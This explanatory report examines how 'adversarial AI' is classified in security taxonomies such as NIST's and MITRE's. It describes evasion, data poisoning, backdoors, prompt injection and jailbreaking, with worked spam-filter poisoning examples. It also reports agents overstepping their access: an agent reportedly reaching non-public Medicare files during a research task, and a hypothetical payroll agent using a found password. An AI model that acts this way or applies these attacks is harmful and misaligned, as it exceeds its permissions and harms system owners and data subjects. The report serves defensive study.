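# Adversarial AI as a threat category in cybersecurity taxonomies

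## What security taxonomies do and how AI enters them

"Adversarial AI" commonly means either attacks on AI systems or attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. This ambiguity causes trouble for threat taxonomies, which sort threats into defined classes by a stated principle, because the two kinds of attack can need different defences and a reader cannot tell from the term alone which kind is meant. For example, one company might warn its industry of adversarial AI because spammers have found wordings that get past its machine-learned spam filter, while another issues the same warning because a criminal has used a chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. The first company may well stop the spammers by retraining its filter. The second cannot retrain a chatbot that belongs to somebody else, and its main defence is still a login that requires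 more than a password.

Both meanings are easy to find in print. Dixon (2018), in *What is adversarial artificial intelligence and why does it matter?*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, defined adversarial AI as the "malicious development and use" of technology with human-like intellectual abilities. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has "The Evolution of Adversarial AI" in its title and covers attackers' misuse of Gemini and other AI tools. In the trade press, SecureWorld's *How Real Is the Threat of Adversarial AI to Cybersecurity?* uses the term for attacks on AI systems, in which attackers copy a model or work out what data went into it. *Adversarial AI*, a glossary entry from the security vendor Abnormal AI, opens with a definition that covers only attacks on AI systems, but a few lines later it lists two categories,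 one of which is AI-powered attacks. MIT Sloan's *What is artificial adversarial intelligence?* uses the reordered term for a defensive method in which researchers use AI to imitate expert attackers.

From here on, "adversarial AI" refers only to attacks that exploit weaknesses of AI systems, except where a source uses the term differently. The deliberate use of AI to violate someone's security or privacy is called "offensive AI."

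### What a taxonomy is for

ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue of attacker behaviour, began as a scoring aid. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, was running exercises on a closely monitored part of its own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented attacker behaviour. Scoring this required a list of behaviours, so MITRE wrote one, and both teams worked from it.

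The later uses grew out of that first one. Analysts write detection rules for behaviours on the list, and these rules may catch an intruder whose malicious file nobody has seen before. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) lists detection rules and security controls among the things MITRE's research centre builds from ATT&CK. Analysts who write threat reports tag what they saw with the catalogue's entries, so that readers can compare intrusions investigated by different firms. Managers check which entries their defences would miss and spend accordingly, or compare competing products against the same list before buying.

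Security taxonomies depend on a shared vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is intended to provide one for other standards and practice guides.

Strom and colleagues call coverage of every ATT&CK technique unrealistic. They also advise against identifying an attacker from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones.

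### Weakness, technique, goal and incident

Much confusion in this area comes from mixing up four things that are fairly distinct in an ordinary intrusion. In one that involves no AI, for example, a payroll clerk gets an email that seems to come from the IT desk, follows the link and types her password into a fake login page. That night the sender logs in as the clerk and changes the bank details of forty employees, so their salaries go to the wrong accounts the next month.

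The weakness is that the payroll system accepts a password with no second check. This weakness would exist even if no one had sent the email. The attack techniques are phishing and then the use of a genuine account. The attacker's final goal is money, but each stage has a nearer goal, such as getting into the system. The incident is what happened to this company on these dates, including the money these forty people lost. A weakness can go unused for years, and one technique can appear in thousands of incidents.

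MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw in software and hardware, while ATT&CK lists what attackers do. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides sources on AI security into those about vulnerabilities, incidents and adversaries. It counts 40 entries in AVID, a vulnerability collection, and cites 1,366 distinct incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026.

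Those figures measure different things, and the larger one is not a count of attacks. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, so an incident does not require an attacker. Its cases include an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian.

MITRE's catalogues divide the attacker's side further, into tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and procedures. A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given stage, and a technique is a way of getting it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an intruder whose tactic is to get credentials and whose technique is to copy them out of the operating system. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, such as copying credentials from one particular place where the system stores them. A procedure is the exact way a real attacker carried out a technique. In the payroll case,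 the first tactic is initial access, the technique is phishing, and the procedure is the specific email and fake page used.

One technique can serve several tactics, so Strom and colleagues treat tactics as tags rather than exclusive categories. They also point out that using a valid account, one of the techniques in the catalogue, is routine office activity. A night login to a payroll clerk's account looks much like her own login in the morning. Whether it is an attack depends on who is behind it and why. The definitions of tactic and technique assume an adversary with a purpose, which is a safe assumption for payroll fraud.

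### The basic attacks on AI

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, while ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit this "statistical, data-based nature", and also use the term for the field that studies these attacks and the defences against them. Six kinds of attack recur.

- **Evasion** means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The spammers' rewording is a case of it. In computer vision, altered images have led models to take stop signs for speed limit signs.
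- **Poisoning** means tampering with training data or a model so that the model later misbehaves. In the backdoor variety it misbehaves only when it meets a trigger of the attacker's choosing, such as a square of white pixels in a picture.
- **Model extraction** means recovering details of a private model, such as its architecture or its parameters. One route, which SecureWorld describes, is to send the model a great many queries and build a clone from the answers.
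- **Membership inference** means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with one disease, a "yes" gives away a diagnosis.
- **Prompt injection** means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that it follows the attacker and not its operator or user. The opening for it is that an application joins untrusted text to its designer's own instructions in a single prompt. An attacker can type the text in directly, or leave it in a web page or document that the model will later fetch.
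- **Jailbreaking** means writing a prompt that makes a model break its own safety rules, for example to get an answer that it would normally refuse.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap because Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection by the mechanism it exploits and a jailbreak by the attacker's goal, so a single prompt can be both. In May 2026, Google's analysts described attackers who told a model to play a security expert, hoping that it would then help them look for flaws in routers. The analysts called this "persona-driven jailbreaking, a simple form of prompt injection". Anyone who counts jailbreaks and prompt injections separately has to decide how to count that prompt.

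### Target, tool and actor

AI can play three roles in a security event, as variations on the payroll fraud show. AI is a target if the sender words the email so that the company's machine-learned filter lets it through. It is a tool if the sender has a chatbot research the clerk and write the email. In the third role, there is no sender, and AI is an actor that nobody directed to do harm. For example, the company might give an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools with limited human direction, a backlog of payroll corrections to clear. The agent finds a manager's password in a shared folder and uses it to open records that it had no permission to see.

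In criminology, Hayward and Maas drew a similar division in 2021 between crimes *with* AI, crimes *against* AI and crimes *by* AI, as Campedelli (2025) reports in *A Criminology of Machines*. Examples of crimes *by* AI include experiments in which trading programs manipulated markets, and a real shopping agent that bought illegal goods online. The scheme fits security closely but not exactly, since a security team has to log what its agent did whether or not a court would call it a crime. Campedelli allows for this by separating deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a machine, from unlawful and criminal behaviour.

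Industry reports have mostly used two of the roles. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* has sections headed "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". The main example in the first section is a script that criminals planned to use for mass break-ins, which exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration program to bypass two-factor authentication. The analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the script contained a made-up severity score and was written in a textbook style.

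In one case from the second part, attackers compromised LiteLLM, software that connects applications to several AI models, and planted a program that stole credentials. They did this without fooling a model or poisoning training data. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers in early 2026 had made no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models and were targeting the software around them. "AI as a target" therefore covers much more than the six attacks above, and how much of it belongs under adversarial AI depends on whether the weakness has to be in the model.

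The third role now has a public case involving a government. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), officials said the agent was working on a health research task at the time. Such a task is ordinary, although the word "hacks" in both headlines suggests an attacker.

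*Deviant Machines* (2026) repeats the criminologists' point that crimes by AI raise problems of agency and attribution that the other two kinds do not. These problems make the Medicare case difficult to catalogue. An analyst can fill in the "how" much as for any other intrusion, but the "why" is supposed to record an adversary's aim. NIST's taxonomy does not obviously help either, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that do not involve adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy.

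### Four tests of sufficiency

Whether the existing schemes are good enough depends on what people use them for. The four tests below are based on those uses. They were developed for this report, not taken from a standards body, and later sections apply them.

1. **Every relevant case has a place.** An event that fits no entry tends to drop out of the statistics and then out of the budget. Relevance depends on what a scheme sets out to do, so NIST's authors do not fail this test merely by leaving accidents out. If no other catalogue takes the accidents in, though, the catalogues as a set do fail it.

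2. **A case does not fall into rival classes without a rule for choosing.** More than one label is fine if there is a principle behind it. NIST's index has prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, and the attacker's objective settles which applies. ATT&CK has a rule for depth: analysts file a procedure under a sub-technique if they know enough, under the parent technique if they do not, and never under both. Between catalogues such rules are harder to find. In its May report Google Threat Intelligence Group entered one activity, the automated registration of accounts with AI providers, both in ATT&CK and in ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

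3. **The entries are detailed enough to act on.** A single class called "AI attack" would pass the first two tests easily and help nobody, since no one can write a detection rule for it. Too much detail does harm as well. Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others described one narrow behaviour, and the whole had grown hard to take in.

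4. **The scheme keeps pace with new attacks.** MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year, and the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. Speed has a price, because each time the maintainers redraw a class, everyone who has used it must relabel old work or live with a break in the record. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. It came out on April 28. Google's report of May 11 still had two of its ATT&CK entries under Defense Evasion.

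## The case for defining adversarial AI as attacks on AI systems

People who reserve "adversarial AI" for attacks on AI systems do so because these attacks exploit a different kind of weakness from those in ordinary software. A programmer can fix a payroll system that accepts a password with no second check by adding the check. But when a spam filter lets a reworded email through, there may well be no faulty line of code to fix. The filter behaved as it was trained to, and the spammer found a case where that behaviour differs from what the owner wanted. On this view, these attacks form a natural class because they have a common cause, their own body of theory and defences that do little against anything else.

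NIST's taxonomy is the most detailed account of this class of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call their subject "adversarial machine learning" rather than "adversarial AI", so their work supports defining the class more directly than it supports the name. They leave traditional attacks on AI systems, such as a break-in at the platform that runs the model, to traditional security taxonomies. By that rule, planting a credential-stealing program in LiteLLM was a traditional attack on AI software and falls outside the class.

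### Evasion and poisoning in a three-word spam filter

Evasion is an optimisation problem, which researchers commonly write like this:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, f is the trained model and δ is the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets more wrong. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker can make, perhaps because a person would notice a bigger one. Some researchers instead look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer.

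Suppose a filter counts three words. "Prize" has a weight of 4, "urgent" has a weight of 1, and "meeting", which is common in office mail, has a weight of −2. The filter multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and blocks any email that scores 4 or more. A spammer's email contains "prize" once and "urgent" once, so it scores 5 and the filter blocks it. The loss is the amount by which the score falls short of 4, and the spammer can add or remove at most one word, so ε is 1.

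| Change | Score | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −1 | Blocked |
| Remove "urgent" | 4 | 0 | Blocked |
| Add "meeting" | 3 | 1 | Delivered |
| Remove "prize" | 1 | 3 | Delivered |

Removing "prize" gives the largest loss, but an email about a prize has to mention it, so the spammer adds "meeting" instead. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attacks on text have this extra constraint because the altered message must keep its meaning. With an image classifier, an attacker can often shift the pixels slightly without anyone noticing.

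In a poisoning attack, the spammer changes one of the filter's weights instead of the email. Suppose the filter relearns its weights every week. For each word, it takes the number of spam emails containing the word, subtracts the number of legitimate emails containing it and divides by ten. "Prize" appeared in 50 spam emails and 10 legitimate ones, so its weight is (50 − 10) / 10 = 4. The spammer then opens accounts with the email provider, sends them 20 emails containing "prize" and marks each one "not spam". The weight falls to (50 − 30) / 10 = 2. The original email now scores 3 and gets through unchanged, as does the same email from any other spammer.

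Poisoning can also make the filter useless to its owner. Suppose "meeting" got its weight of −2 from 5 spam emails and 25 legitimate ones. The spammer sends 60 spam emails containing the word, and recipients correctly mark them as spam. The weight rises to (65 − 25) / 10 = 4, and the filter starts to block genuine invitations. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues designed an attack much like this against real spam-filtering methods, using spam stuffed with words from legitimate emails.

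### Shared theory and shared defences

The case for treating these attacks as a natural class depends on how widely the same mathematics applies. In the toy filter, the spammer can tell from the weights which word to change. In a neural network, an attacker can use the gradient in the same way, because it measures how the loss responds to a small change in each part of the input. Researchers have used versions of this method against models that handle images, speech, video, text and malware.

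Attacks also transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack on it and then use that attack against a target whose internals are unknown. Vassilev and colleagues report that one explanation is that different models learn decision boundaries that partly coincide. By contrast, a method for breaking into one firm's payroll software would not normally work on a rival product written independently.

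The defences are specific to the class too. The best known is adversarial training, in which the developer adds attack examples to the training data with their correct labels. The toy filter shows why this works and how it can lead to legitimate email being blocked. The owner starts from the original weights and adds 20 copies of the email containing "meeting", all marked as spam. The weights become 6 for "prize", 3 for "urgent" and 0 for "meeting", so that email now scores 9 and the filter blocks it. But an invitation to a meeting of the prize committee, which used to score 2, now scores 6, so the filter blocks it too. Real models show the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

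Randomised smoothing is another defence. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer, which gives a provable guarantee against changes up to a certain size. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no small change will alter the output, but it takes a lot of computation and scales badly to large networks. Both methods address attacks on a model, so neither would stop a payroll clerk from typing her password into a fake page.

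These defences have a poor record, which is part of the argument for treating the attacks separately. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without assuming something about the attack. Common machine learning algorithms lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that modern cryptography often has. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. NIST presents its result as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. A firm that accepts this would budget to defend a model for as long as the model is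 in use.

Real attacks fit the theory less well. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers went through 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred pictures rather than solving an optimisation problem. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some with masks or deepfakes. Prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to pass off fake driving licences.

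A blurred picture still exploits the way the classifier learned, so crude methods like this belong in the category. The wigs are a weaker example, because they might have fooled a busy human clerk too. The defences also overlap with ordinary security. To protect training data, the same paper recommends access controls and records of where the data came from, which are familiar to any security team.

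### How NIST sorts the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Attacks on AI systems can be classified first by the type of system they target. Predictive AI outputs a label or a number, such as "spam" or a house price, while generative AI produces new content. The main attacks on predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. The main attacks on generative systems are poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material the model will later read. The distinction depends more on the task than on the model, because generative models can also do predictive work. A language model that only sorts mail presumably belongs with the predictive systems.

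The two halves have more in common than their separate lists suggest. In a recent attack on chatbots, researchers drew a forbidden word using text characters, and a chatbot that censored the plain word gave out the harmful information. This has been classified as evasion because it changed the output without changing the meaning of the input.

Attacks happen at two stages of an AI system's life cycle, training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and most privacy attacks happen once the model is in use. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later show it to the finished model.

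Attackers' goals are mostly the traditional ones in computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, and an attack on integrity makes it give the answers the attacker wants. An attack on privacy leaks restricted information. Privacy here covers the theft of a company's model as well as the exposure of patients' records, although most security taxonomies would call both breaches of confidentiality. Attackers of generative systems can have one more goal, enabling misuse, which means bypassing the protections that keep a model from helping with harmful things.

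"Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations" lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, the ability to send queries, and "label limit". Label limit is actually a restriction on attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels, such as a spammer whose messages recipients mark as spam.

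Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack they know everything about it, in a black-box attack they know little or nothing and can at most send queries, and gray-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers study white-box attacks because a defence that withstands them should withstand the others.

All three attacks on the spam filter fit this scheme. The table is based on the assumptions that the spammer found "meeting" by trial and error, and that the poisoner knew the filter counted words but did not know the weights.

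| | Adding "meeting" to the email | Marking prize emails "not spam" | Sending spam that mentions meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Predictive | Predictive | Predictive |
| Stage | Deployment | Training | Training |
| Goal | Integrity | Integrity | Availability |
| Capability | Queries | Training data, with labels | Training data, without labels |
| Knowledge | Black-box | Gray-box | Gray-box |
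| Index entry | Black-box Evasion (.025) | Targeted Poisoning (.024) | Clean-label Poisoning (.012) |

The numbers come from an index at the front of the March 2025 edition, which lists 23 numbered attacks under five headings. Each number starts with NISTAML, and the first two digits after the point usually match the heading: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply chain attacks.

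An analyst who counts attacks by number alone will lose the goal of some of them. Prompt injection has the number .018, which looks like an attack on availability, under all four of its headings. Because it is the only entry under misuse, no attack has a number beginning with 04. Model poisoning has different numbers under availability, integrity and supply chain. The first two show the attack's goal, while the third shows only the route by which the tampered model arrived. An easy fix is to record the heading together with the number.

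The scheme is usefully detailed. It pairs the main classes of attack with ways to reduce the risk and gives the known limits of each. The owner of the spam filter would learn, for instance, that monitoring ordinary measures of accuracy usually exposes an availability attack, while targeted poisoning is much harder to defend against.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

NIST's first version was a draft dated October 30, 2019, by one author from NIST and four from MITRE. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns et al., 2019) reviewed more than a dozen surveys of the field and arranged the material under attacks, defences and consequences, to match the usual parts of a risk assessment. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. The draft separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defences and may not be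 what the attacker wanted.

The outline by Tabassi and colleagues already included poisoning and evasion. It classed model extraction and membership inference as "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker learns by querying the model. It had no entry for prompts, and it came three years before ChatGPT. It also described attackers as having "malevolent intentions", whereas the 2025 edition's definitions of attacks on availability and integrity require only "deliberate interference", which fits the many researchers who attack a system to show that it can be done.

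NIST never finalised the 2019 draft, and withdrew it on March 8, 2023 in favour of a new draft that led to the January 2024 edition. In that edition, Vassilev and colleagues classified attacks by type of machine learning, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They also added generative models, and listed "large language model" and "chatbot" among the keywords.

Two authors from the American and British government AI institutes joined for the March 2025 edition, which has the numbered index, a short section on agent security and the argument for counting attacks on misuse protections. According to that edition, developers had begun to build such protections into their models, which gave attackers a new target.

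NIST published the latest version, SP 2400-102, as a draft on November 9, 2026, and will take comments until December 18. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. The abstract still describes a hierarchy of methods, stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the classification principle seems largely unchanged.

Agents make the outer boundary of NIST's 2025 taxonomy harder to maintain. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent reads it and copies files from a company server. The weakness lies in how the model treats text, but the damage is ordinary data theft. The 2025 index partly covers this case with an entry called "Compromising connected resources", under privacy. As developers give agents more tools, analysts will more often need both NIST's taxonomy and a general one to describe a single event.

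NIST also updates its taxonomy more slowly than MITRE, which revises ATT&CK twice a year. More than four years passed between the first draft and the first final edition. The next edition took 14 months, and the draft centred on agents came about 20 months after that. Slow updates matter less for a taxonomy than for a catalogue of techniques, because a new technique often fits an existing class, as the character drawing did. But anyone who needed a detailed index of attacks on agents in early 2026 had to use another source.

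### Why the new draft says "SI"

The 2026 draft covers "SI systems" (for "super intelligence") where the earlier editions covered "AI systems", but only the term has changed. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that told federal agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

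Outside NIST's draft, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* in December, when some agencies were still writing "AI". A reader who applies that meaning to the draft will misread it badly, because the draft's "SI systems" presumably include a spam filter that learns its word weights from examples.

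*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, also defines "SI agents" without requiring them to outperform a person. Under its definition, an SI agent is a system that can take in information and act on its own towards a given goal. It typically consists of a generative model and scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools.

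For classification, then, AI and SI are synonyms, so a crosswalk between NIST's editions should match them one to one. A search for "AI systems" will miss the new abstract, though the draft's keywords still begin with "artificial intelligence".

### How far European usage agrees

European law covers much the same class of attacks without calling it adversarial AI. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. For vulnerabilities specific to AI, it lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. Most of these match NIST's categories, and the list does not include using AI to attack other targets.

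The agreement has limits. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection by name, although its general duty to resist interference by outsiders could cover it. The term "model flaws" is also broad enough to include defects that nobody has attacked, which NIST's taxonomy excludes. The article sets duties only for high-risk systems, so its list was not meant to be a full taxonomy.

In 2020 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguished between securing AI, using AI for defence and using AI maliciously. The first category is close to NIST's subject. European usage therefore supports treating attacks on AI separately, but it does not settle which category should be called "adversarial".

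### Whether "enabling misuse" undermines the definition

NIST's fourth goal, misuse, seems to include the use of AI as a tool, which the narrow sense is supposed to exclude. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a phishing email is using AI this way, and NIST's index places the jailbreak under misuse. If this counts as an attack *on* AI, a critic can fairly ask how attacking AI differs from using it to attack others.

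A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a phishing email and then sends it to a payroll clerk has done two separate things. Vassilev and colleagues count attacks that "circumvent or disrupt these protections", which covers the jailbreak but not the phishing. Each can happen without the other. A researcher may jailbreak the chatbot, note the result and delete the email. Another criminal may get an equally good email from a model that has no protections, or by presenting the request as one for a routine IT notice, which any chatbot would write. The clerk then faces the same phishing attack, but no one has attacked an AI system, unless disguising the request counts as circumventing the protections.

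Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI also need different defences. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests more reliably, for example, does not protect a clerk from a phishing email written by a different model.

This reply holds, but the label "misuse" still fits badly. The taxonomy is meant to classify attackers' goals by the system property they want to violate. Availability, integrity and privacy are such properties, but misuse affects other people afterwards. A name such as "violation of usage restrictions" would describe what the attacker does to the system, and it would cover both the researcher who deletes the email and the criminal who sends it.

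Renaming would also not change the fact that whether a prompt counts as an attack of this kind depends on what the developer forbids. Suppose a developer lets its chatbot help anyone look for flaws in routers, then restricts this to verified security professionals. A prompt that was an ordinary request before the change would now count as a jailbreak, and the number of recorded attacks would rise even though users had not changed their behaviour. Evasion of a spam filter is less affected, because the correct label of an email does not depend on the filter's terms of use. Figures on misuse attacks are therefore hard to compare between developers, or over time for one developer, unless the records include the rule that each attacker got round.

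## The case for separating adversarial AI from offensive AI

NIST's taxonomy covers jailbreaking a model to get a phishing email, but not the phishing itself. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) describe a second class that does, offensive AI, which they define as the use of AI to attack any target, including another AI. They define adversarial AI as attacks on AI. In their view, academic papers and the press conflate the two and often misunderstand how they interact.

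### Two overlapping classes

Schröer and colleagues draw adversarial AI and offensive AI as overlapping classes in a Venn diagram. An attack's target is separate from its means, so AI can be either, both or neither. AI is the target in the spam filter example and the means in the payroll fraud example.

| | The target is an AI model | The target is something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker uses no AI** | A spammer adds "meeting" to an email by hand (adversarial AI) | A thief guesses the payroll clerk's password (neither) |
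| **The attacker uses AI** | A spammer's own model rewords the email until the filter lets it through (both) | A chatbot writes the phishing email to the clerk (offensive AI) |

The first column depends on what counts as attacking AI. The distinction Schröer and colleagues draw between an AI model and an AI system helps here. In the spam example, the model is the set of learned word weights, while the system also includes the mail server, the login page and perhaps a list of blocked senders.

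An attacker can send a chatbot so many requests that its servers stop answering. The same flood would take down an online shop, and the same defences would protect both. Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, count such a flood as adversarial machine learning, alongside data poisoning. That is hard to reconcile with the main reason for having the category, which is that attacks on models have a common cause and need their own defences.

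An attack can also succeed against the model but still be stopped by the rest of the system. An email misclassified as safe based on its word weights may still be blocked because the sender's address is on the blocked list.

Schröer and colleagues add that an adversarial technique is not necessarily malicious. Billy Hewlett, who leads AI research at a security company, described a defensive use in Palo Alto Networks' *Defending against Adversarial AI and Deepfakes with Billy Hewlett and Tony Huynh* (2024). His team uses an attacking AI to supply examples for adversarial training of the company's own malware detector. To test this, the team trained one detector on data from March and another on the same data plus the attack examples, then ran both on files from April. The second did better, even though real attackers had not written the examples.

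That work doesn't count as offensive AI, although it uses AI to attack AI and so seems to belong in the bottom left cell of the table. Offensive AI is defined as a deliberate violation of somebody's security or privacy, and a company that attacks its own detector violates nobody's. The definition of adversarial AI depends only on technique, while the definition of offensive AI also depends on purpose and permission.

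### From forecasts to intrusions

Early discussion of offensive AI was mostly forecasting. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that the only publicly disclosed offensive uses of AI until then were experiments by "white hat" researchers, who look for flaws so that others can fix them.

In July 2021, Mirsky and colleagues released a literature review and expert survey that *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) treats as a record of the field before ChatGPT. They identified 33 offensive capabilities and sorted them into automation, campaign resilience, credential theft, exploit development, information gathering and stealth. They expected AI to help mainly with the early steps of an attack, because the technology was "not mature enough" for agents that could attack without human supervision.

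Schröer and colleagues also follow offensive AI through the stages of an intrusion. Companies have published real or likely cases from early stages and late ones:

- **Reconnaissance.** KPMG's *Navigating the adversarial AI landscape* describes DarkGPT, a tool built on GPT-4 in 2024 that searches collections of leaked passwords for a way into a victim's network.
- **Preparation.** Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and GPT to write scripts and tools for attacks on Mexican government organisations, as the security company Sophos recounts in *A double-edged bleeding edge*.
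- **Initial access.** In mid-2023, KPMG's investigators saw a ransomware group pose as IT staff on the phone to get into networks. KPMG lists the case under deepfakes, because such callers can use AI to change their voices.
- **Execution.** LameHug, malware that attackers used against Ukrainian government targets in 2025, asked a language model on a public hosting service to write its commands during the attack.
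- **Movement through the network.** In a campaign known as GTG-1002, Claude Code collected keys and access tokens and used them to move across a victim's cloud systems.
- **Use of the stolen data.** In January 2024, KPMG found that ransomware actors had probably used generative AI to sort through what they had taken.

Attack agents are no longer hypothetical, though the paper by Schröer and colleagues still described them that way in mid-2025. That November, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had directed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at about thirty government and infrastructure targets. According to Sophos, the humans supplied the strategy and the agent decided what to probe next.

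None of these stages requires the victim to own any AI. Sophos points out that existing detection still works on code or emails that a model wrote and a human sent, although defenders should expect to see more of them and expect them to change faster. LameHug is harder to catch because its commands differ from one machine to the next. Its calls to an AI service are one of the few reliable signs of it.

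A separate class also lets researchers measure things that make little sense for attacks on models. Mehra and colleagues score how much effort an attacker needs to use AI against an ordinary software flaw. At each of four stages, from reconnaissance to exploitation, the score is 0 if a suitable AI tool already exists. It is 1 if the attacker would have to train a model but could find the data, 2 if software could generate the data, and 3 otherwise. The flaw's overall score is the lowest of the four. Their example, a help-desk product whose login form accepts database commands, scores 0.

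The method has a weakness that has probably grown since it was published. A flaw scores 0 if even one stage is easy, and a chatbot can now help with reconnaissance for almost any published flaw. If nearly every flaw scores 0, a company cannot use the score to decide which to fix first. Mehra and colleagues do let analysts use a weighted average instead, and they call for more empirical testing.

### Rival uses of the two terms

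Some researchers use "offensive AI" for the whole subject. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) applies it to "attacks against and using AI systems" and has one chapter on each. The chapter on attacks against AI systems, which includes adversarial machine learning, is too broad. Its section on trojanised models, which should be about AI models with hidden malicious behaviour, discusses Zeus and Stuxnet, neither of which attacked a machine learning model. Zeus was malware that infected millions of ordinary computers, and Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges.

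Mehra and colleagues use the term "offensive AI" in two ways in one paper. Their abstract reserves it for AI "used offensively to attack non-AI assets", which would exclude adversarial machine learning. In the second section, citing Mirsky and colleagues, they divide offensive AI into attacks using AI and adversarial machine learning, and say they will mostly deal with the former.

The term is broader outside computer security. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes AI that people use to "disrupt systems and societies". Its examples include autonomous weapons and deepfakes used in influence operations.

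Security companies more often use "adversarial AI" too broadly. KPMG calls it "an emerging threat" and illustrates it mainly with criminals' chatbots, deepfakes and phishing. Only one of its examples, a language model that researchers altered to spread misinformation, is close to the narrow sense. The threat-intelligence company CYJAX lists AI-powered phishing and deepfake fraud before saying that "adversarial AI is no longer a future risk". Because both companies sell advice about the threat, their pages are evidence of little beyond how companies use the term.

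Some companies use the word "adversarial" inconsistently. A glossary page from CrowdStrike, a security firm, contrasts adversarial AI with "traditional cyber threats" such as phishing. But CrowdStrike's *AI vs. AI*, whose full title refers to a race between "adversarial and defensive intelligence", uses "adversarial" for attackers who use AI, partly to write phishing emails. A later heading in the same piece calls this "offensive AI".

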